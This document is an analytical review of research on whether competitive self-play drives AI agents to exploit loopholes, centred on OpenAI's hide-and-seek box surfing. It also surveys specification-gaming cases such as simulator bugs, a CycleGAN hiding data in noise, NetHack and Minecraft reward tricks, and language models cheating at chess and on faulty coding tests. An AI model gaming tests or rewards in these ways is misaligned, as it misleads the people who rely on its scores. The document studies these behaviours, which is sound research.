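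If the same happens with loopholes, ten arms races in one environment may all find the same one. But an arms race can find a loophole even if it innovates only briefly. In hide-and-seek, box surfing was the fifth of six stages. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues themselves credit competition for resources with producing innovations that exploited badly specified goals and errors in environments. Their source is a collection of anecdotes, which cannot show how often the same exploits would have appeared without competition.

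### Premise 4: a rival has no defence against a new loophole

The first seeker to surf has a large advantage because hiders have had no reason to guard against it. A fixed opponent is just as unprepared and stays that way. A learning opponent can find a defence, and in a zero-sum game it has a strong incentive to do so, since the hiders lose whatever the seeker gains.

Suppose that in the invented example the hiders also learn to lock the boxes, so that surfing wins only 10 per cent of games and its expected reward falls from +0.20 to −0.80. If another strategy has a higher expected reward, the seekers will stop surfing, even though the movement rule still permits it. A lone seeker that used the same trick to enter a sealed shelter could keep using it throughout training.

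Competition can therefore suppress loopholes as well as expose them. Researchers could record more loopholes under self-play if they count every one that agents find during training, but fewer if they count only those that fully trained agents still use.

In Bansal and colleagues' penalty shootout, a better rival exposed a weak strategy. The agents normally received small rewards for basic skills, such as standing up, early in training, and were later rewarded only for the result. When the researchers kept the small rewards throughout training, the kicker learned to carry the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, and the defender learned to stay on its feet without defending. A defender trained the normal way easily beat this kicker.

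Rivals suppress only the exploits that lower their own reward. In a strictly zero-sum game, every profitable exploit does this, but many training rewards include terms that both sides can collect. For example, a defender who earns a bonus for standing up does not take that bonus away from the kicker, so the kicker has no reason to stop the defender from earning it. In the wrestling game, agents with permanent small rewards just learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring.

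Other loopholes survive because the rival has no way to counter them, as in the food protection game, or not enough time, as with the small hider teams that could not lock every box. A successful defence may also fade. Dennehy describes a proposed mechanism in which resistant bacteria grow more slowly, so when viruses become rare, vulnerable bacteria take over again and the viruses recover. One experiment looked for this effect but did not find it. Still, learning agents could lose a defence in a similar way if they stopped meeting the exploit it blocks.

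Competition also removes tricks that work against only one kind of opponent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts self-play, which looks for the most robust solutions, with methods that look for every possible way to beat a given opponent. A designer who wants a complete list of an environment's loopholes has reason to prefer the second kind.

Suppressing a loophole can also keep the search going. Once the hiders can stop surfing, the seekers have a reason to look for something else. An arms race could discard the loopholes that are easy to block, one after another, until one side finds a loophole that the other cannot block. The losing side can then no longer gain by changing, and the race stalls. The hiders who ran away behind a piece of wall had found such a loophole. An arms race may also settle into a cycle or an equilibrium before then, and some environments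 may contain no such loophole.

### Which premises are peculiar to competition

Premise 1 can hold without a rival, because an open-ended score also keeps up the pressure to improve. Premise 2 can too, since a strong fixed opponent or a designer can close the intended routes. Premise 3 is partly specific to competition. A scripted sequence of challenges can lead an agent to new situations, but it cannot adjust to what the agent has just learned. The replayed parasites in Zaman and colleagues' study had the same limitation. However, a teacher program that changed the tasks based on the agent's behavior could make some of these adjustments without competing against it.

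The part of premise 4 that supports the argument, that a rival is unprepared, is also true of fixed opponents. Only a learning rival gains by ending the exploit, which makes loopholes less likely to last. If the argument is right, agents in live self-play should pick up and abandon more loopholes during training than agents in the other kinds of training. The loopholes still in use at the end should mostly be those that a rival cannot block, or can block only at a large disadvantage to itself.

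## What the hide-and-seek experiment shows about cause

If arms races lead agents to loopholes, the exploits in OpenAI's experiment should have appeared after the other team had closed off easier ways to win. Baker and colleagues reported when each main strategy appeared, so this can be checked for box surfing. They described the other exploits only as anecdotes.

### The order of the strategies

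At first the agents moved around aimlessly. Then the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. The table shows what came next. The timings are approximate and come from Baker and colleagues, except for the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine. Quanta also gives a slightly later figure for surfing, almost 390 million episodes.

| New strategy | Team | Episodes since the previous strategy | Total episodes |
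| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building forts | Hiders | – | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts by ramp | Seekers | 75 million | 100 million |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 10 million | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 270 million | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | 70–80 million | 458 million |

Each strategy counters the one before it. This is good evidence that each was worth learning only in a particular situation, but weaker evidence that a learning rival had to create that situation, since a designer could have built the forts and locked the ramps instead.

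The long wait for surfing is more informative. By about 110 million episodes, the hiders were locking the ramps away, which was their last new strategy before surfing appeared at 380 million. For the 270 million episodes in between, the seekers faced much the same problem. The hiders were still learning and may have become quicker or tidier builders, but they did nothing new that would explain why surfing appeared when it did. The arms race seems to have made surfing worth learning, and the seekers then found it through a very long search. If so, training against a frozen copy of the hiders from episode 110 million might have led to surfing just as well as training against hiders that kept learning.

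A reasonable objection to this reading is that frozen hiders would keep any bad habits they had, such as leaving a gap in a certain kind of fort. The seekers might have learned to exploit those habits and earned enough reward that surfing offered little more. Live hiders would have closed the gaps and kept the seekers losing. The published timings fit both explanations, and Baker and colleagues did not report a run against frozen hiders that could distinguish between them. Their main graph also averages only three runs, too few to show how much the wait for surfing varies between runs.

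The seekers took much longer to find new strategies than the hiders took to counter them. This is probably because a hider only has to go to an object, move it if necessary, and lock it, while a surfing seeker has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grip it, and steer it to the fort. The early steps bring no reward by themselves, although Quanta Magazine points out that a seeker on top of a box can see over the walls.

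If the researchers had stopped at 200 million episodes, when the agents had already learned the last strategy the researchers expected, they would have reported four stages and no box surfing, even though the two teams had competed throughout. Competition alone was not enough in other runs either, since agents trained with the smallest batches of experience never reached even the ramp defence in their allotted episodes.

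### Which exploits needed the arms race

Surfing depended on the hiders building forts that seekers could not walk into, putting the ramps where seekers could not use them to climb in, and leaving some boxes unlocked. Seekers still needed the locked ramps to get onto the boxes, which were too high to climb without one. Of the reported exploits, surfing has the clearest connection to the arms race.

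The hiders that ran away endlessly behind a piece of wall are at the other extreme. They needed an opponent that would come looking for them, but their trick was not a response to any clever strategy by the seekers. A scripted seeker that walked towards any hider it saw would have given them the same reason to run.

This conclusion rests on how the trick works, not on when it appeared. Dharna and colleagues place it in early builds of the arena, but they give no episode count to show when in training it appeared. They write that the hiders would always win. Packt Hub, a technology site that repeated the captions from OpenAI's videos, describes a milder version in which the hiders run off with a box, and only "in rare cases". The two accounts may describe different builds, or perhaps few hiders discovered the trick but those who did were unbeatable.

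The researchers responded to this exploit with an outer wall and a penalty for leaving the arena. Without these, the arms race could have stalled before any seeker used a ramp or surfed on a box, so the six stages depended partly on the designers.

Patching also biases the published evidence. Researchers usually fix an exploit as soon as it ruins training, then publish results from the version that works. Exploits that need little competition are therefore likely to appear in the discarded versions and be reported only as anecdotes, while those that need a long arms race are more likely to appear in the main results. Baker and colleagues' main graph shows box surfing but not endless running. Someone who looked only at that graph would overestimate how much loopholes depend on competition.

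It is harder to tell whether competition caused the two ramp exploits. In one, hiders pushed a ramp through the wall. In the other, as Packt Hub describes it, seekers who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch themselves upwards. Neither account includes a date, a number of runs or a description of what the other team was doing. Hiders benefit from removing ramps only if seekers use them, so the first exploit would fit an arms race. But a hider could also have pushed a ramp through the wall by accident, long before it had any reason to, and the accounts don't show which happened.

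According to Dharna and colleagues, the first builds had no outer wall, so hiders could not have pushed a ramp through one. The designers seem to have made that exploit possible when they closed off the arena to stop a different one.

### Novelty instead of competition

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the arena without hide-and-seek, rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had rarely been in. They wanted to know whether curiosity alone would lead agents to use objects as purposefully as competition had.

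Their main method was count-based exploration. The training program counts how many times the agent has been in each state s, and pays a reward that shrinks as the count N(s) grows, usually in proportion to 1/√N(s). A first visit might earn 1 and a hundredth visit 0.1. What counts as a state is the designer's choice, and the researchers tried three descriptions:

- a lone agent, with only the boxes' positions on the floor;
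- a lone agent, with the boxes' positions, rotation and velocity;
- one to three agents, with everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

They also tried random network distillation with the fullest description. This method uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict that list. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar observations, so its error can serve as the reward for novelty.

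The researchers ran each version with three seeds. They started the agents and objects in one quarter of the arena to leave new ground to explore, and measured how far the agents and boxes moved. Agents moved the boxes most when the description contained only the boxes' positions. Movement fell as the description grew, especially movement of the boxes. With the full description, random network distillation did slightly better than counting.

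This is probably because a longer description gives an agent easier ways to find something new. If only the boxes' positions count, the agent has to push a box to a new place. If rotation also counts, it can turn a box on the spot, and if its own position counts, it can just walk around. The number of states also grows very quickly. If each quantity has ten possible values, a box has 100 positions on the floor but 100,000 combinations of position, rotation and velocity.

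Baker and colleagues conclude that a designer who uses count-based exploration in a complicated environment must select the important features by hand, which self-play doesn't require. OpenAI also reports in its article that the novelty-seeking agents moved objects around in a "seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This is decent evidence that competition leads to more purposeful use of objects.

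The movement measurements are poor evidence about loopholes because the researchers did not count exploits. An agent that moves objects aimlessly may be just as likely to push a ramp through a wall as one that is trying to hide. OpenAI warns in its article that object movement is an ambiguous measure, since the total distance does not show where the agents were taking the objects.

The set-up also made surfing unlikely. The researchers removed the ramps for most of the novelty-seeking agents, so those agents had no way to get onto a box. Even with a ramp, they would have had little reason to surf, because an agent rewarded for moving a box to a new place can drag it there from the ground, and there was no fort to get into. Removing the opponent also removed the goal, so any difference in behaviour could come from either change.

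A second comparison did give both kinds of agent the same goals. The researchers took agents already trained on hide-and-seek or on count-based exploration, trained them further on new tasks, and compared them with agents that started from scratch. According to OpenAI's article, the hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but not drastically, and they did not learn much faster. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be easily adapted. One way competition could increase the risk of loopholes is by producing much stronger learners in general, but in that case the hide-and-seek agents should have had a bigger advantage in these tests.

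### A lone seeker with the same goal

*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) includes a task close to the single-agent control that OpenAI's experiment lacked. In this task, Ramp-Use, a single seeker in OpenAI's environment has to use the only ramp to get into a closed room where a hider sits motionless.

The experimenters trained seekers for 25 million time steps with each of five methods, using three seeds per method. Seekers trained in the ordinary way, on randomly chosen starting arrangements, succeeded in 15.3 per cent of attempts on average, and results varied widely between seeds. A method that began near the goal and gradually moved the starting point further away raised the success rate to 76.7 per cent. The best method reached 99.7 per cent. It began with easy arrangements and added slight variations of each one the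 seeker solved.

Twenty-five million steps would fill about 104,000 full-length games of hide-and-seek, whereas OpenAI's seekers needed about 100 million games to start using ramps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's seekers had to learn in varied rooms with several boxes and against hiders who moved, and for the first 25 million games there were no forts to climb into. Still, the result shows that a seeker can learn to use a ramp without a learning rival. It also suggests that competition helps because it tends to raise the difficulty as agents improve. Seekers without a learning rival mostly failed when they met easy and hard arrangements in no particular order, but succeeded when the difficulty rose with their skill.

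Ramp use is an intended route, however, and the experimenters set up a task that required it. Someone could design a series of lessons leading to box surfing without already knowing about box surfing. The goal could simply be to get inside a fort, with the ramps locked at the edge of the arena and some boxes loose.

Researchers can also change one feature of the game and train the agents again from scratch. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a separate study with a different environment, varied the players' relative speed, a reward based on visibility, and the randomness of the map to find out which strategies depended on which features. In OpenAI's arena, researchers could lock the ramps from the first episode and see whether seekers begin to surf sooner. They could also change the movement rule so that agents can push themselves along only when standing on the ground. This would make surfing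 impossible, and researchers could then see whether the arms race leads to another loophole or stops.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

If a loophole appeared in every repetition of the experiment, it would be easier to attribute to something systematic in the training. The closest repetition is *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which used the same environment settings, network design and learning settings as the original. Its purpose was to test a faster system for large-scale training, and agents trained on that system reached the ramp defence up to five times sooner than OpenAI's had. In an arena twice the size, agents needed almost twice as long to reach that stage with the same computing resources.

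Mei and colleagues list four stages, ending with the hiders locking the ramps, and do not mention surfing. This doesn't count as a failure to reproduce surfing, because they measured the time to the fourth stage, and in the original experiment surfing took another 270 million episodes to appear. The repetition does confirm that the first four stages were not peculiar to OpenAI's training system, but it is not fully independent, because Yi Wu was an author of both papers.

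*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a simpler game, with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and one room with a door. Agents went through the same four stages. Again there was no surfing, but the hiders need the only box to build their fort, so the seeker has no loose box to ride.

The two sides reached a stable outcome with half as much experience as in ordinary self-play when the experimenters started many games partway through, in situations where the agents' estimates of their own prospects were changing quickly or were very uncertain. While the seekers were learning to use ramps, for instance, many games began with the seeker already close to the room's walls. The opponents were still learning, so the experiment doesn't test training without competition. But it does show that much of an arms race's length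 can come from the difficulty of reaching the right situation by chance. That difficulty may also explain much of the long wait for surfing.

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent version of the experiment that replaces beginners with pretrained AI models, which already know a great deal. The models played one against one, and the hider prepared the scene before the seeker's turn. They saw only computer-generated images from their own viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, both sides reviewed what had gone wrong and added written lessons to a file for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10. One seeker fell short on its first leap, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

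Round 10 is at most 50 games into the run, compared with about 100 million for OpenAI's seekers. Chi and colleagues caution against treating this as a ratio of efficiency, since their agents started with knowledge of ramps and walls and only had to learn to handle them. OpenAI's experiment may even have been described in the models' pretraining data. The agents still faced an opponent that changed from round to round, so the experiment does not remove competition. It suggests that a long arms race matters less when agents start with the relevant ideas. A model that already has the idea of box surfing would not need 270 million episodes to discover it. Chi and colleagues do not report that any agent surfed, but a few dozen games are too few to conclude that none would.

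*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) made a bigger change by adding drone-like flight. An agent that can fly over walls has less reason to surf, so this version would be a poor test of whether surfing recurs.

A different simulator would provide a better test. Madrona, an engine for running many simulated environments, includes a 3D hide-and-seek game that calculates collisions differently from MuJoCo. If agents in that game moved by OpenAI's rule, surfing should be possible there too, though pushing a ramp through a wall might not be. A long self-play run there, repeated with lone seekers outside a ready-made fort, would show whether surfing recurs and whether seekers learn it without a rival.

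## Loopholes without competition, and competition without loopholes

Every seeker in OpenAI's experiment trained against a learning rival. But other researchers have trained many agents alone or against fixed opponents, and some of those agents found loopholes too.

### Exploits without a learning rival

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and simple neural networks that moved their joints. A program tested a few hundred creatures, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered copies and crossbreeds of the survivors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sims first scored walkers by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. The program instead produced tall, stiff creatures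 that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. The physics was correct, but the score counted speed that came from the energy creatures had by starting upright. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

The swimmers exploited the simulator itself. Its first version used Euler's method, which treats velocity as constant during each time step. For a part that swings back and forth without friction, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

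1 + ω²h²,

where ω measures how fast the part swings (in radians per second) and h is the length of the step. If h is 0.01 seconds, a part with ω = 1 gains 0.01 per cent per step, but a part with ω = 20 gains 4 per cent. Real energy would stay the same. Sims's creatures learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. The jumpers found a bug in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way.

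None of this took long by later standards. Sims's published runs used about 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, or at most 30,000 trials, whereas box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes. Some exploits appear even sooner. Lehman and colleagues describe how Feldt, in 1997, evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which looked like a very gentle landing.

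Sims also evolved creatures to compete with each other, which allows a rough comparison. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature scored 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂). Tall creatures could win by toppling onto the cube, so falling over worked with a rival as well as without one. To prevent this, Sims let the bodies settle first and made taller creatures start further back. Under these rules, creatures learned to cover the cube, bat it aside or shove their opponent away, and Sims described no physics exploits among these strategies. But the simulator was more accurate by then, and Sims did not count how often either kind of creature exploited loopholes.

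#### A circuit, a learned game and a humanoid

Physical hardware can have loopholes too. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, Bird and Layzell (2002) used evolution to set the switches on a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. Circuits earned points for producing any measurable signal, coming close to the target frequency and keeping it steady.

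One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency kept changing. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The researchers had measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal looked steady enough over that time. A longer measurement might have shown that the frequency was unstable.

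Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a playable, learned imitation of the video game Doom, in which monsters threw fireballs. Two networks generated the imitation. One compressed each frame of the game into a short code, and the other learned to predict the next code from the current one and the player's action. A small third network, the controller, then learned to survive in the imitation. It found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, and if a fireball began to form, the agent could move to make it vanish.

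The real game offers no such defence. The second network had learned from a limited sample of play, so its predictions were unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and the controller learned to steer it into those situations. The controller could do this efficiently because it received the second network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The loophole was in the network that imitated the game, and the monsters, though opponents of a sort, did not learn from being beaten.

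Batra and colleagues (2024) removed a rule that usually ends a simulated humanoid's training episode when its torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time and stops the agent's thrashing on the floor from obscuring the good steps it took earlier. The researchers wanted to collect as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they wondered what would happen without the rule. They had assumed that neither foot could stay off the ground throughout. But the agent fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly touched the ground.

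This would be a loophole for a designer who wanted a walking robot, but Batra and colleagues were looking for unusual ways of moving. The result still matters for the comparison with OpenAI's novelty-seeking agents, whose exploits nobody counted, because it shows that even without a rival, a search for new behaviour can lead to something the designers thought impossible.

#### An opponent that never changes

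The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In early experiments the agents' reward rose as hoped, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the simulator let them act. The built-in program, a fairly good player, then took over the agents' units and fought the battle for them. The researchers closed the loophole by changing what happened at the boundary.

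The enemy stayed the same throughout, so there was no arms race. The boundary trick only required that reaching the boundary be easier than winning the battle. In another version of the task, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including some whose shields grew back. They learned to spare these units, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. An enemy that learned might have made both tricks less rewarding by attacking while its units recovered and by learning to beat the built-in program.

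These cases show that agents can find loopholes without a learning rival. A rival could still make them more likely to do so, just as smoking makes lung cancer much more likely even though people who have never smoked also get it.

### When the intended route is out of reach

The StarCraft agents and the box-surfing seekers both faced opponents that were hard to beat by the expected means. That difficulty alone may have led them to loopholes. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues had language models play chess against a much stronger engine, which left the models almost no chance of winning fairly. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cheated. The engine did not adapt to them, so the cheating cannot have come from an arms race.

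A single very strong engine can't show how much the hopelessness mattered, because the same models might also have cheated against a weak one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess test a toy setting and offer a wider range of tasks. They gave language models, mostly from 2025, eight settings in which an unintended action would score well. In four of them, a model that behaved properly could not pass:

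- In a sales task, the valid sales were too few to meet the model's quota.
- In a data-entry task, one set of instructions was missing, but the automatic check required an answer to every item.
- In an easy and a hard set of coding problems, one of the tests demanded a wrong output.

Models cheated most, on average, in the easy coding set, the sales task and a multiple-choice test. In the multiple-choice test, a model could answer the question correctly, but according to its instructions, a particular wrong answer would earn the most points. So models cheat even when they can do the task properly, if cheating scores more. They cheated less in the data-entry task and the hard coding set, even though those tasks were impossible to do properly. On hard coding problems, a model has to solve the rest of the problem before it can cheat on the faulty test, and many attempts probably never got that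 far.

Models cheated substantially less, though still sometimes, when they could withdraw from a task they were unable to complete. This is better evidence that hopelessness matters, and it fits the increase in cheating that Roth and colleagues saw in harder text games. An explicit instruction not to exploit the flaw reduced cheating similarly.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which one model had received additional reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the model with the extra training cheated more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase across the pairs was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The training included mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, which involve no opponent. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough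 in the complicated tasks to cheat.

#### Greater skill can work either way

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game, with extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents succeeded 40 per cent of the time, an unprecedented rate, but did so without leaving the first level. They hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which made them hallucinate. Every monster then kept changing its appearance, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete when one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found the trick, and the researchers suspect that their method explored more deeply.

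In Minecraft, greater skill had the opposite effect. Agents could make an item appear in their inventory without crafting it by closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but it earned the reward for making a real one. An agent that started from a model of general human play learned to do this, but one whose starting model had been trained further on the first few minutes of human play did not. The researchers think the second agent already knew crafting well enough to make real tools, which led to larger rewards later.

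A stronger agent may search more widely and find more loopholes, or it may need them less because it can already earn reward the intended way. If the second effect is large, self-play could make cheating less attractive than training against an unbeatable engine would, because in a symmetric game an agent can always earn some reward by playing well against an evenly matched copy of itself. But hide-and-seek is asymmetric, and the seekers had little success for long periods after the hiders locked away the ramps.

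Chess would be a good place to test this. Researchers could have the same language model play a series of fixed engines, from easily beatable to unbeatable, and measure how often it cheats against each. They could then replace each engine with a learning opponent of equal strength. If the rate of cheating depended only on the model's chance of winning, the rate should not change.

### Self-play without reported loopholes

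Competition has also produced much surprising play with no reported loophole. Google DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero by self-play for 40 days. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, its lead researcher, David Silver, says that it rediscovered the standard corner patterns people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own. An earlier version, AlphaGo, astonished experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol by playing a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Krakovna and colleagues use that move as an example of the creativity a designer can expect from a correctly specified task.

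Go leaves little room for loopholes. The board has 361 points, and a program can check exactly whether a move is legal and who has won. It doesn't have to approximate collisions or divide continuous time into steps, as a physics simulator does. The same is true of chess. Go programs trained by self-play still have weaknesses that other programs can exploit, but these are flaws in how the programs play, and changing the rules would not be the natural way to fix them.

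A strategy can be very surprising without exploiting a loophole. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. The bets were legal and effective, and professionals have since adopted them.

Exact rules don't prevent loopholes if the surrounding software is fragile. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, a neural network trained by evolution, won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their internal boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Judged by what someone would have to fix, this is mainly an opponent weakness,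 although the organisers could also have prevented it by limiting the size of the board, as Go does.

#### Physical games

Go and chess can't show what happens when agents train by self-play in an imperfect simulator. Bansal and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they used MuJoCo, the simulator in which OpenAI's agents later learned to box surf. Their agents competed at racing, sumo wrestling, penalty kicks, and a game in which one agent had to block the other's path. They learned to duck under a raised arm, knock opponents down with their heads, and step aside at the edge of the ring when an opponent charged. The paper describes agents that exploited the small rewards for basic skills, but none that exploited the physics or the rules.

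The games offered fewer opportunities for loopholes than hide-and-seek. Apart from the agents' bodies, the only movable object was a ball, which the agents couldn't grip or lock. Training was also shorter. In the sumo comparison, agents trained for about 6,000 rounds of 409,600 samples each, or roughly 2.5 billion steps. OpenAI's seekers started box surfing after about 90 billion steps.

The rules also prevented several easy ways of avoiding the intended contest. In the blocking game, a blocker that stopped its opponent but ended on the ground received no reward, so it could not win by lying in the way. Both sumo wrestlers received the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat, which gave them a reason not to stand still. The defender in the penalty game received extra reward for touching the ball and for staying upright, and Bansal and colleagues write that these bonuses made its behaviour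 look more realistic. They don't describe its earlier behaviour, so they may have seen an exploit and removed it, or they may only have disliked the defender's style.

A missing report is therefore weak evidence that agents found no loophole. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that agents in some environment found one, and that researchers who see a loophole mention it 30 per cent of the time. If a paper mentions none, the chance that the agents found one falls only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41 per cent. If researchers mentioned 90 per cent of loopholes, it would fall to 9 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, but Lehman and colleagues also say that researchers often just fix the bug and carry on. Researchers may also fail to notice an exploit that only makes an agent slightly faster or stronger.

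NetHack shows that even an environment's long record of use may be weak evidence that it has no loopholes. The hallucination trick had always been possible, but a researcher who surveyed the earlier algorithms would have found no trace of it.

### Why catalogues cannot give rates

Single papers provide little evidence on this question, and counting cases across published collections may be misleading because of how the cases were gathered. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also took stories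 from interviews and publications.

Here, an exploit is any unintended way to score well, whether the flaw was in the reward, the environment or the judge. The 26 entries in Dharna and colleagues' collection divide as follows.

| | Exploit | Other surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rival during training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| No learning rival | 17 | 2 | 19 |

Some of these classifications are debatable, but changing a few would not affect the main point. The editors' choice of cases explains why systems with learning rivals exploited a flaw in only 3 of 7 cases, while the others did so in 17 of 19. The difference is not evidence that competition protects against loopholes. The four successes with learning rivals were included because AlphaGo, Libratus, two Diplomacy programs and some agents in repeated games did something remarkable. An ordinary run that produced competent,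 unsurprising agents would not have been interesting enough to include, whether it used self-play or a single agent.

Calculating a rate requires the number of runs, or at least of projects, in which an exploit could have appeared. Let C be the number of projects with learning rivals in the pool from which the stories came, and S the number without. If researchers were equally likely to report an exploit from either group, the rates would be proportional to 3/C and 17/S, and the rate with learning rivals would be higher whenever S/C exceeded 17/3, or about 5.7. The same 20 stories would therefore suggest that competition increases the risk if S were ten times C, but that it reduces the risk if S were only twice C. Nobody has counted the projects, and equal reporting is doubtful too, since a vivid video of agents outwitting each other is more likely to circulate than a log file.

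Adding the collections together would not solve the problem, because some exploits would be counted twice. Dharna and colleagues present their collection as a sequel to Lehman and colleagues', and Lehman and Clune co-wrote both. Krakovna also co-wrote the newer collection, which retells cases from her earlier list, including a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

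The three exploits with learning rivals also show that a rival can be present without being the cause. One occurred in hide-and-seek and another in CycleGAN, a program that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. CycleGAN passed the test of recovering the original photograph by hiding its details in the map as faint noise. Its rival was a network that learned to tell generated images from real ones, but the trick got around the separate test of recovering the photograph.

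The third exploit arose in PAIRED, a method designed by Dennis and colleagues (2020) in which one agent creates challenges for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The creator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it should look for challenges that are possible but that the protagonist has not yet mastered. In an experiment with simulated robots, the creator could change the resistance of a joint during the episode. It appeared to recognise which robot it was dealing with, and made the task hard for the protagonist and easy for the antagonist. This increased its reward without giving the protagonist useful practice. The researchers never fully worked out how it told the two apart. A lone agent could not have found this loophole, because the reward depended on comparing two learners, but cooperation between the creator and the antagonist mattered as much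 as the rivalry.

The count shows that exploits occur without a learning rival in many kinds of system, including evolved hardware, game-playing agents and language models, so no single training method or simulator is responsible. One small collection contains at least 17 such exploits, but the count doesn't measure how many runs it takes to get one.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could compare how often models cheated because they recorded the attempts without cheating as well as those with it. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and two Claude models had the lowest, and the researchers could calculate a margin of error for each rate. Developers of self-play systems could start a similar record by publishing how many runs they inspected, how closely, and how many contained an exploit. The record would include runs from versions of the environment they later abandoned.

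## How the mix of opponents changes what agents exploit

The exploits in such a record could also depend on which opponents the agents met. A trick that beats only one rival is worth learning if the agent seldom meets any other, while a loophole in the environment may keep working when the opponents change.

### Four ways to choose opponents

The simplest opponent is a copy of the agent's latest version. It always matches the agent's strength, and developers don't need to store old versions. But training against it alone can lead to overfitting, forgetting and cycling.

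If developers add past copies to prevent this, they have to decide how far back to go. In their sumo game, Bansal and colleagues drew opponents at random from a range of past versions and varied how far back the range went. They then had the trained agents fight one another. Humanoids that had trained against only the latest version won 25 per cent of their matches on average, compared with 63 per cent for those that had trained against the most recent half of the history and 35 per cent for those that had used all of it. For four-legged agents, the figures were 34, 36 and 50 per cent, in the same order. The researchers suggest that very early versions of the humanoid made poor opponents because they couldn't stand up, whereas even an untrained four-legged agent is a fair opponent in a small ring.

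A large pool can also waste training on opponents that the agent already beats. Weighted sampling draws the hard ones more often. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for this. If the pursuing drones score ρ against an old evader, on a scale from 0 to 1, that evader's weight in the draw is

(1 − ρ)².

If the pursuers scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three evaders, those evaders would have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81 and make up about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of the weighted draws. Half of all episodes used the latest evader instead, to keep the pursuers improving.

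Pursuers trained with weighted sampling caught the strongest evader in 88.4 per cent of test episodes, compared with 22.5 per cent for pursuers trained against only the latest copy of their evader and 3.5 per cent for pursuers trained against a scripted evader. This comparison favours weighted sampling, because its pursuers had trained alongside the strongest evader. But they also caught the evader from the latest-copy run 93.3 per cent of the time, while the pursuers that had trained with that evader caught it only 50.9 per cent of the time.

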